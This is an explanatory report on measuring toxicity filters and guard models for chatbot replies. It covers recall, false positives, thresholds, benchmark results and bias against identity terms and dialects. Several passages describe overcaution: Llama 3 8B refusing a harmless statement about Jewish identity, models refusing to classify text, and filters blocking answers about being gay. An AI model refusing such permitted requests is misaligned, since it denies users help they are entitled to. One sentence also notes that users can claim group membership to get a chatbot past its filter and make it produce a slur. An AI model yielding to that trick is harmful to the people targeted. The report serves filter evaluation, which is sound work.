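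Doubtful labels probably also lower the measured recall more for insults than for profanity, because labellers should agree more often about profanity. Van Aken and colleagues thought that 23% of the missed comments were not toxic, and that 53% of the comments counted as false flags were toxic.

The order of the categories isn't fixed, however. Xu and colleagues group personal attacks with profanity, describing both as more explicit than hate speech. They also count mild words such as "stupid" as profanity, whereas Khatri and colleagues label "you're stupid" an insult. If an operator moves such replies from insults to profanity, the remaining insults are harder to detect on average, so recall for insults falls even though the classifier catches the same replies as before. Published recall figures for "insults" are therefore comparable only if the replies were labeled under similar rules.

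### Using the figures today

Recall is the most useful part of Amazon's results because it doesn't depend on the definition of accuracy or the base rate. An operator reading the results in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that an n-gram classifier would catch most profanity but, at the published setting, miss most insults. Recall on insults was 40%, so the 93% accuracy figure is misleading on its own.

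Amazon published results at only one threshold for each category, so they don't show whether 40% was the most the insult classifier could catch. A lower threshold might have caught more insults but also raised more false flags. The results also don't show how much better the classifiers were than a word list. Amazon later tested an 800-word list, but the two sets of results can't be compared because the later test used a broader rule and counted all kinds of sensitive text together.

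The 2017 figures are out of date for filters in use today. Ram and colleagues wrote that effective filters needed more research, and Amazon was testing neural networks within about a year. The chatbots have also changed, since most teams in 2017 used templates or retrieved replies from existing dialogue, and only a few deployed models that wrote their own. Filters then often had to catch offensive remarks that people had written on internet forums, whereas a current chatbot's filter has to judge text that a language model writes in reply to a particular user.

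## How well current guard models detect toxic replies

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply breaks a stated policy. It processes the policy, the message and the reply together, so it can in principle catch replies that are toxic only in context, whereas Amazon's 2017 classifiers added up evidence from short runs of words. On clear-cut examples, the best guard models now catch about 95% of harmful replies and flag almost no harmless ones. On harder examples, even good models have flagged 15% or more of the harmless texts.

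### From policy to verdict

Most guard models work in roughly the same way:

1. A program puts the policy, the user's message and the chatbot's reply into a fixed template, with an instruction to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The policy is usually a list of forbidden categories.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
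3. The program takes the more likely label as the verdict. Some models then name a category or explain the decision.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program blocks or replaces the reply.

The probabilities from step 2 can also be used to compute a score. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.60, with the rest spread over other tokens. The verdict is "safe", but the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33, so an operator with a threshold of 0.25 would block the reply. The score lets the operator choose among many operating points instead of being limited to the verdict's single one.

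The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models label news comments, 7.6% of which human raters had called toxic. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, gave 57% of the comments a toxicity probability above 0.5. The researchers then raised the threshold until the model flagged only 7.6%. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, they asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of using token probabilities. An operator can do the same when a service doesn't reveal those probabilities.

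Guard models differ in how much of their policy an operator can change. According to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Google's ShieldGemma covers four kinds of text (sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing), while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the operator writes. An operator who forbids unrequested profanity may need a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, because a fixed list of categories may not include it.

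Guard models' category labels and explanations are less reliable than their verdicts. When Wu and colleagues had four families of guard models sort users' prompts into nine risk categories, the best F1 was 0.62, so an operator who wants to treat threats differently from insults should test the category labels separately. They also compared the models' explanations with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence, and on replies the best word-overlap score was only 14%. Some mismatch is unavoidable because an explanation includes words that aren't in the marked passages.

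### Strict and loose modes

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The two modes are therefore two thresholds on a very coarse scale, much like AWS's filter strengths.

Neither strict nor loose mode is always better. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on several public test sets. Its average F1 on users' prompts was 0.77 in strict mode and 0.84 in loose mode, but on replies it was 0.79 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The better mode for a test set probably depends on whether its labellers counted controversial text as harmful. The tested model's developers use the better mode for each test set in their own averages, which therefore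 overstate performance for an operator who has to choose one mode in advance.

Zhu and colleagues also trained guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These models had an average F1 of 0.75 on text replies, slightly below Qwen3Guard in either mode, so reasoning first doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

A separate version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply token by token as it streams, without waiting for the full text. It flags the reply only if it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, because flagging on a single token would stop too many harmless replies. The developers report that this version scores about two points lower on average than the one that checks the whole reply.

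### Prompting a general model to do the same job

An operator can also ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of commercial and free filters, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) told general models to answer this question with only 1 or 0. They also tried a longer instruction about content moderation, with and without a list of harm categories. The table shows the share of 1,400 user prompts that each model classified correctly.

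| Model | Short instruction | Longer instruction | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

No single wording was best for all four, and the choice of wording had a large effect. With the short instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than a filter that flags everything, which would have scored 78.6% on this mostly harmful set. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every general model in their main comparison, so their figures understate what Claude can do. An operator should try several wordings on a labelled test set before rejecting a model.

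General models also sometimes give no verdict, for example because they refuse to process the text. In the main comparison on replies, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for about 7% of the examples. Its error rates exclude these examples, but the operator of a live filter has to decide in advance whether to send replies that get no verdict.

### The BELLS-O results

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of the researchers sells a guard model. They tested 23 of the systems on replies, using 1,000 harmful prompt-reply pairs and 300 harmless ones, and ran nearly every system five times. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on users' prompts, 100 of which were hate speech.

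| System | Kind | Recall on replies | False-positive rate on replies | Seconds per reply | Recall on hateful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | general model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 91% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 75% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 82% |
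| Lakera Guard | moderation service | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general model | 93.1% | 0.0% | 2.13 | 82% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, strict | guard model | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.05 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general model | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.66 | 60% |
| WildGuard | guard model | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.18 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 91.3% | 0.0% | – | 62% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | guard model | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 | 71% |
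| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | 76% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | guard model | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Azure analyze-text | moderation service | – | – | – | 90% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 95.8% of the harmful replies in strict mode and 88.8% in loose mode. Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless replies, though its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. It added no false positives on this test because none of the harmless replies was controversial.

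The differences in recall among the first five systems are small enough to be chance, but the systems differ more clearly in false positives and speed. Ministral 3B had the highest recall, but in a service where one reply in 200 is toxic, wrongly flagging 6.9% of harmless replies would mean that only about 7% of its flags were correct. The guard models were generally measured as faster than the general-purpose models, partly because many of them ran on rented cloud machines where only the computation was timed, while the times for online services include the network. Among online services, the guard models were still about three times as fast.

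Ministral's first place is also a little doubtful, because a related Mistral model wrote all the harmful replies. In an early run on prompts, Ministral had a suspiciously high recall of 97%, and Waibl and colleagues concluded that it was picking up the related model's writing style. After they had another model paraphrase the machine-written prompts, Ministral's recall fell to 94%. They paraphrased the replies too, but couldn't check that this worked because they had no human-written replies.

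### What the BELLS-O test leaves out

The researchers included only text that they considered clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They expect borderline text to raise false-positive rates but did not measure this effect. The harmless replies answered everyday requests, so the test includes few of the cases that cause trouble in practice, such as a history essay that quotes a slur. Paraphrasing may have made the harmful replies even easier to detect, because it removed some of their hedges.

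The kinds of harm the test covers matter even more. The ten categories in the reply test include weapons, hacking, fraud, privacy, self-harm and cheating, but not profanity or insults. A typical harmful reply gives polite instructions for doing serious harm. A recall of 95.8% on such replies is little evidence that the model would catch "you're stupid".

Waibl and colleagues also left hate speech out of the reply test. Most of their hateful prompts were statements, not requests, and the chatbot's replies tended to agree with them without adding new harmful information. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect. Many operators would want a filter to catch such replies, but the test doesn't measure whether any system can.

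The closest evidence is the test on hateful prompts, where recall was mostly lower than on harmful replies. GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the harmful replies but only 64% of the hateful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of those prompts. The eight systems not in the table caught between 66% and 84%. With 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference between 82% and 86% but not the difference between 42% and 85%.

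One of the hateful prompts claims that people in wheelchairs are faking it for attention. It contains no slur and asks for nothing dangerous. General models whose instructions mentioned only "harmful" text may not have counted such a statement as harmful, and adding hate speech to the instructions might have helped.

Choosing a toxicity filter by overall recall would also have been a mistake. Microsoft's Azure analyze-text caught 53% of all harmful prompts, the second-worst result of the 24 systems, because it missed nearly all the prompts about hacking and privacy. It caught 90% of the hate speech prompts, the second-best result, although this comes from a single run.

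### Three harder tests

TRACE has a harder mix of replies. Wu and colleagues used unsafe prompts, some of them disguised, from nine risk categories, and safe prompts from real conversations. Four small language models, two of them modified to refuse rarely, answered in English or Chinese. Three larger models then voted on whether each reply was safe, and labeled 45% unsafe.

The 18 guard models had F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.86 on these replies. Flagging every reply would have given an F1 of about 0.62, and four of the models did worse. The best was Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, with 83% precision and 89% recall. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.84, compared with about 0.98 on the BELLS-O replies. WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 mostly erred by missing unsafe replies, while Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma mostly erred by blocking safe ones.

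F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, so two models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their own guard model came within one F1 point of the strongest open model while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

ShieldGemma's smallest version made the opposite mistake in BELLS-O, where it caught only 18% of the harmful replies and raised no false flags. Its narrow policy could explain the misses, but not why its mistakes differed between the two tests. The most likely explanation is that the two teams set the model up differently, for example by giving it a different policy text or reading its verdict differently. A guard model's published score depends on its template and threshold as well as on the model itself.

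News comments are further from chatbot replies but closer to everyday rudeness. Yue and Vance used 1.25 million comments, most of which had four human raters, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the comments. Even if those included every toxic comment, its precision would be at most about 35%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample, so its precision would be at most about 28%.

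The word "you" caused some of Haiku's false positives. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. Single human raters flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. When the researchers used Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings to flag only as many comments as the raters had, Cohen's kappa was 0.31. Both flagged 7.5% of the comments, so this kappa implies that precision and recall were both about 36%. All seven language models in the study still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

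This would be a serious problem for an output filter, since chatbots constantly address the user as "you". But Haiku did not over-flag the word in the chatbot conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, perhaps because people rarely use it there to start an argument. The finding justifies comparing false flags on replies with and without "you", but not assuming that output filters have this bias.

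Chat messages on Twitch, a live-streaming site, are even shorter and harder to understand. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) tested two general models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 500 chat messages from a political channel and 500 from a gaming channel. Three people labelled each message. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

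| Channel and model | Toxic messages | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Llama 3 | 7.8% | 81% | 30% | 16% |
| Political, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7.8% | 90% | 25% | 23% |
| Gaming, Llama 3 | 23% | 90% | 37% | 46% |
| Gaming, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 23% | 87% | 32% | 55% |

Both models caught most of the toxic messages, but about two thirds or more of their flags were wrong. They are small and old by current standards. A larger model would probably do better, but it would not fix everything, because part of the difficulty was understanding references specific to each channel. Many messages contained emotes, small named pictures that often belong to one channel, and Llama 3 could describe only about a fifth of the channels' own emotes.

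Ansari and colleagues got better precision by training a small classifier on Llama 3's numerical representations of labelled Twitch messages. On two new days of chat, 63% and 61% of its flags were correct. These messages differ from those in the first test, so the size of the improvement is inexact, but the result suggests that a few hundred local examples can help more than a general model's knowledge.

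### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference in precision comes from the base rate. The next table shows what the precision of four results would have been if 5% of the texts had been toxic, calculated with the formula from the first section.

| Model and test | Toxic or harmful texts | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B, BELLS-O replies | 77% | 6.9% | 98% | 42% |
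| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, TRACE replies | 45% | 15% | 83% | 24% |
| Llama 3, political Twitch channel | 7.8% | 16% | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 3, gaming Twitch channel | 23% | 46% | 37% | 9% |

The best guard model on TRACE had 83% precision and the old Llama 3 had 30% on the political Twitch channel, but they wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless texts. Haiku's false-positive rate on news comments was also at least 15%. Llama 3 had higher precision on the gaming Twitch channel than on the political one, but only because a larger share of the messages there were toxic. With equal shares, its precision would have been lower on the gaming channel.

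False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 55%, mostly because the researchers chose the harmless texts in different ways. The base rate doesn't explain this range. In BELLS-O, the harmless texts were answers to ordinary requests. In TRACE, some were safe answers to unsafe prompts, and such answers share much of their vocabulary with unsafe replies. For the Twitch test, the researchers kept only messages that an older classifier had flagged, so every harmless message was a false positive from that classifier. The same models would probably have flagged a much smaller share of ordinary chat. Their recall might have been lower too, because the test left out the toxic messages that the older classifier had missed.

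The tests also apply different rules. In one TRACE example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a reply labelled safe, a general overview of investment products, as unqualified financial advice. In another, it passed a crude, sexually suggestive story as harmless comedy. Neither mistake has much to do with profanity or insults, and an operator with a different rule might not count the second as a mistake.

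Finally, the labels vary in quality. A news comment counted as toxic if at least two of four raters called it toxic, so some of Haiku's errors are on comments that the raters also disagreed about. TRACE's labels come mainly from language models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard are also built on Qwen, which may have helped them agree with those labels.

BELLS-O, TRACE and the news and Twitch studies compare models with one another but publish no comparison with a word list, so they don't show how many toxic replies a current guard model catches that a list would miss. The 2018 Amazon test did compare a list with BiLSTMs, but it used users' messages, and its models are now old. An operator can find this out for one chatbot by running both filters on the same labelled replies and counting the toxic ones caught by both, by only the list, by only the guard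 model, and by neither. The harmless replies that only the guard model flagged are also worth reading, since they often show where the model's policy differs from the operator's rule.

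## Testing whose harmless speech is blocked

A filter's overall false-positive rate can be low even when its rate for replies about a particular group is high, because those replies are a small share of the total. For example, a filter might check 10,000 harmless replies, only 300 of which mention that somebody is gay.

| Harmless replies | Number | Blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
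| Mention that somebody is gay | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All others | 9,700 | 110 | 1.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

An operator who saw only the bottom row would probably accept this filter, although it blocks harmless replies about gay people about 26 times as often as other harmless replies. A random test set is unlikely to expose the problem. Measuring the 30% block rate to within 5 percentage points takes 323 harmless replies about gay people, and a random sample would need about 10,800 harmless replies to include that many. An operator can more easily search recorded replies for identity terms or write test sentences.

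### What one word list removed from the web

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's builders had dropped every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad" words, which includes "sex" as well as slurs. This filter removed less than 8% of the pages overall, but a much larger share of the pages in some dialects of English.

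| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures include pages that deserved removal, so they are not false-positive rates. The dialect labels are also uncertain, since they came from a program trained on tweets and US census data. But many of the removed pages were harmless. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

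Among the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships. An output filter that uses this list and splits words at hyphens would find "sex" in "same-sex marriage" and block an answer about marriage law.

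### How a classifier learns that "gay" is toxic

A classifier can make similar mistakes without a word list. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

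If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, 100,000 comments would break down like this:

- 9,600 comments are toxic, and 3% of these, or 288, contain "gay".
- 500 comments of any kind contain "gay", so 212 of them are harmless.
- A comment that contains "gay" is therefore toxic 288 times in 500, or 58% of the time.

A naive Bayes classifier would give the word "gay" a ratio of about 13, higher than the invented ratio of 10 for "bastard" in the earlier example. Jigsaw's classifier was a convolutional neural network, which can take neighbouring words into account, but it had too few harmless examples to learn when "gay" was part of an insult. The problem would have arisen even if every label had been correct, because people on those pages seldom mentioned gay people except to insult somebody.

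### African American English and the labellers

Sometimes a classifier blocks harmless speech partly because of the labels it was trained on. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a BiLSTM on the tweets that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had collected with the Hatebase list. They then compared its errors on tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English, using a program to estimate each tweet's dialect.

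| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets. This was possible only because the test had so few non-offensive tweets in that dialect. If all errors came to 5.7% of the African American English tweets, at most 12% of those tweets were non-offensive.

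The 46.3% may overstate the harm to an operator's users, because tweets labelled as hate speech also counted as "non-offensive". The study therefore counted it as an error when the classifier called hate speech offensive, but a filter that forbids both hate speech and offensive language would be right to block those tweets. A classifier trained on a different set of tweets showed a similar gap, wrongly classifying 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

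To find out how much the labellers contributed, Sap and colleagues had people label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Labellers who weren't told the dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1% when labellers were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the labellers were white. Some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct.

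Labellers' ratings also vary with their beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

An output filter checks the chatbot's replies, which are usually in standard English, so dialect matters mostly when a user asks for song lyrics, dialogue or help with their own writing. It matters much more if the same filter also checks users' messages, as AWS's does. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English.

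### Matched sentences

Recorded replies show how often a filter makes mistakes, but not always why. Functional tests use short, carefully written sentences to isolate one cause at a time. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 such sentences after interviewing staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". A filter that flags both is probably reacting to the word "immigrants".

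The sentences fall into 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Some tests separate slurs used as attacks from reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Other tests cover people who quote a hateful statement to condemn it. For each sentence in the final set, at least four of five labellers agreed with the intended label, so few errors should be due to doubtful labels.

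Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, an early transformer, trained on tweets collected for studies from 2017 and 2018. They also tested Perspective and the commercial filter SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

| Kind of sentence | Should the filter flag it? | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | yes | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
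| Slur used as an attack | yes | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | no | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Hateful statement quoted and condemned | no | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | no | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Neutral mention of a group | no | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Swearing without hate | no | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

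All four filters flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used as attacks. They clearly weren't distinguishing between the two uses, but the two tests contain different mixtures of slurs, so this doesn't prove that the filters treat reclaimed slurs as more hateful. The BERT models and Perspective handled swearing much better, flagging most of the hateful sentences that contained it and almost none of the harmless ones. SiftNinja avoided most other false flags, but only because it missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

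Training data explain some of the differences. The BERT model trained on the 2017 tweets allowed 17 of 19 sentences with a reclaimed form of the N-word, while Perspective flagged all 19. Labellers in the 2017 study had called many such tweets offensive but not hateful, and Röttger and colleagues treated those tweets as harmless when training the model.

A good score on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the test sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. A filter could pass every test and still block a long answer about the history of a slur. The tests also need adapting for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

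An operator should also adapt the expected answers to a chatbot. A chatbot doesn't belong to any group that has reclaimed a slur, so the operator may forbid it to use one in its own voice. Each exception to this rule, such as explaining the word or correcting the spelling in a user's poem, should have its own test sentences.

### Commercial services and guard models

Commercial filters still had these problems in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They sent more than five million queries, using harmful and harmless texts from four public datasets. The results for three of the datasets are below.

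| Service | Long comments wrongly flagged | Short posts wrongly flagged | Posts in a stereotype dataset wrongly flagged | Harmful posts in the stereotype dataset missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
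| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective's 3.3% probably flatters it, because Jigsaw published that dataset. All five services wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless short posts.

Results for some groups were much worse than the averages. On the fourth dataset, which contains machine-written sentences, Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of harmless texts overall. Of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, 200 were toxic and 200 were harmless. The service flagged 385 of them, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

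Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the identity term in a sentence and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with a majority-group term. Such a gap is better evidence of bias than a difference in false-positive rates, which could arise because the texts about one group were harder to judge. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test. The services have changed since, so an operator should repeat the test rather than rely on that ranking.

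Newer guard models can show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran word lists and guard models on web sentences that mentioned transgender or cisgender people.

| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Shortened Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
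| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary text, because every sentence had already triggered at least one of four older filters. Some of the difference could also come from correct flags, if more of the transgender mentions came from pornographic pages. However, two students who read a sample would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. They were choosing training data, and the sample overrepresented cases on which the filters disagreed, so 91.3% isn't a false-positive rate for chatbot replies.

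Models still have difficulty judging reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared the judgements of four moderation models and four general models with those of people from the groups that three slurs target. None of the eight models agreed reliably with those people, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The moderation models had no clear advantage. The test had only 300 posts, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, are no longer the strongest available.

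Smaller general models can fail on much easier text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about how hard and freeing it was for the writer to come out to their parents. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged it, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

Operators should also compare how much toxic text is missed for each group, because an audit of false positives alone can make a model look fair when it isn't. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that, for Llama Guard 3, the share of biased text missed differed by 0.51 between groups, while the false-positive rate differed by only 0.046.

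### Remedies and their cost in recall

**Balancing the training data** reduces recall less than the other remedies do. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms, choosing them so that each term was no more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones of similar length. They measured how far each term's false-positive rate was from the overall rate. The total difference fell by only 29%, though adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it at all. The area under the ROC curve on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, so any loss of recall was probably small.

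Röttger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reclaimed slurs, negated hate and condemnations of hate. The developer should write new training sentences and keep HateCheck for testing, since a classifier trained on the test sentences could pass the test without improving on anything else.

Balancing harmless examples doesn't fix biased labels. When labels are biased against a dialect, an operator can change the training method or have people who know the dialect relabel the data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, 2020) trains a classifier to detect toxic text while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English, and reports fewer false positives. The classifier could miss real insults in the dialect, because some of those signs may also help identify them.

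**Separate thresholds** are quicker to set up, but they can reduce protection for the affected group. Suppose that, besides the 300 harmless replies about gay people in the first example, there are 20 toxic ones, and the filter catches 18. The operator then raises the threshold for replies that mention gay people. False positives fall from 90 to 15, but the filter now catches only 12 of the toxic replies. Many of the six additional toxic replies it misses are probably homophobic. If the chatbot also gives hundreds of other toxic replies, these six would barely change overall recall.

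A program can easily recognise an identity term, but using a separate threshold for each dialect requires it to identify a writer's dialect, which it will sometimes get wrong. Choosing a different single threshold for all posts doesn't remove the gap in false-positive rates either. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots these rates for posts in African American and Standard American English, and the rate for African American English is higher at every threshold except the extremes.

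Adding context, such as the user's question, can reduce false positives without lowering recall if the filter uses it well. But extra instructions may not be enough. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. Users can also exploit context to get around the filter, since anyone can claim to belong to a group to make the chatbot produce a slur.

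**Removing words from the list** has the most predictable drawback. The operator can search labelled replies for each entry and count the toxic ones that no other entry would catch. If removing "sex" frees 200 harmless replies and lets through three toxic ones, removing it is clearly worthwhile for most chatbots. The shortened Hatebase list flagged only 3.5% of the transgender mentions in Stranisci and colleagues' test because it concentrates on racist and misogynist slurs. It would also miss most of the sexual content that the C4 list was meant to remove.

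### If the chatbot can simply try again

One defence of over-blocking is that a chatbot can write another answer. Deleting somebody's post silences them, but blocking a chatbot's reply may make the user wait only a second. Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a classifier from the harm it causes, which depends on what happens to flagged text. If the filter blocked 30% of harmless drafts at random, only 2.7% of questions would still have no answer after three attempts. An operator could reasonably accept that to catch more toxic replies.

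The argument works when a draft happens to use a blocked word, but not when that word is the subject of the question. If a user asks how to tell their parents that they are gay, almost every useful draft will contain "gay" or a similar word. Each draft is then about equally likely to be blocked, and the filter may reject them all or pass only a vague answer that avoids the subject, which the operator's logs would record as a success.

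These failures also affect the same people repeatedly. If the chatbot doesn't retry and blocks are independent, then at the rates in the first example, a user who asks 20 harmless questions about being gay is almost certain to have at least one answer blocked, compared with a 20% chance for a user who asks 20 about other topics.

The wording of a refusal can make it worse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3 8B refused a prompt containing the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory or offensive. The user loses the answer and learns that the service treats an ordinary statement about who they are as a possible offence. The model itself refused, without a separate filter, but a filter's prewritten notice could have the same effect.

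## Setting the threshold, combining the methods and keeping the filter current

On a busy service, even a small error rate means many errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day, 1,000 of them toxic. The table applies the error rates measured for the 800-word list and the best-known BiLSTM in Amazon's 2018 test, and for the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B in BELLS-O.

| Filter | Toxic replies caught | Toxic replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
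|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 246 | 754 | about 1,000 | 20% |
| BiLSTM | 920 | 80 | about 30,000 | 3% |
| Guard model, if it never flags harmless replies | 958 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| Guard model, if it flags 1% of harmless replies | 958 | 42 | about 10,000 | 9% |

The guard model has two rows because it flagged none of the 300 harmless replies in its test, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, about 1 in 20 samples of 300 harmless replies would still contain no false flags. As a rule of thumb, a filter that flags none of n harmless replies could have a true rate of up to about 3/n. To be confident that the filter blocks no more than 1,000 harmless replies a day, the operator would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless replies and find no false flags.

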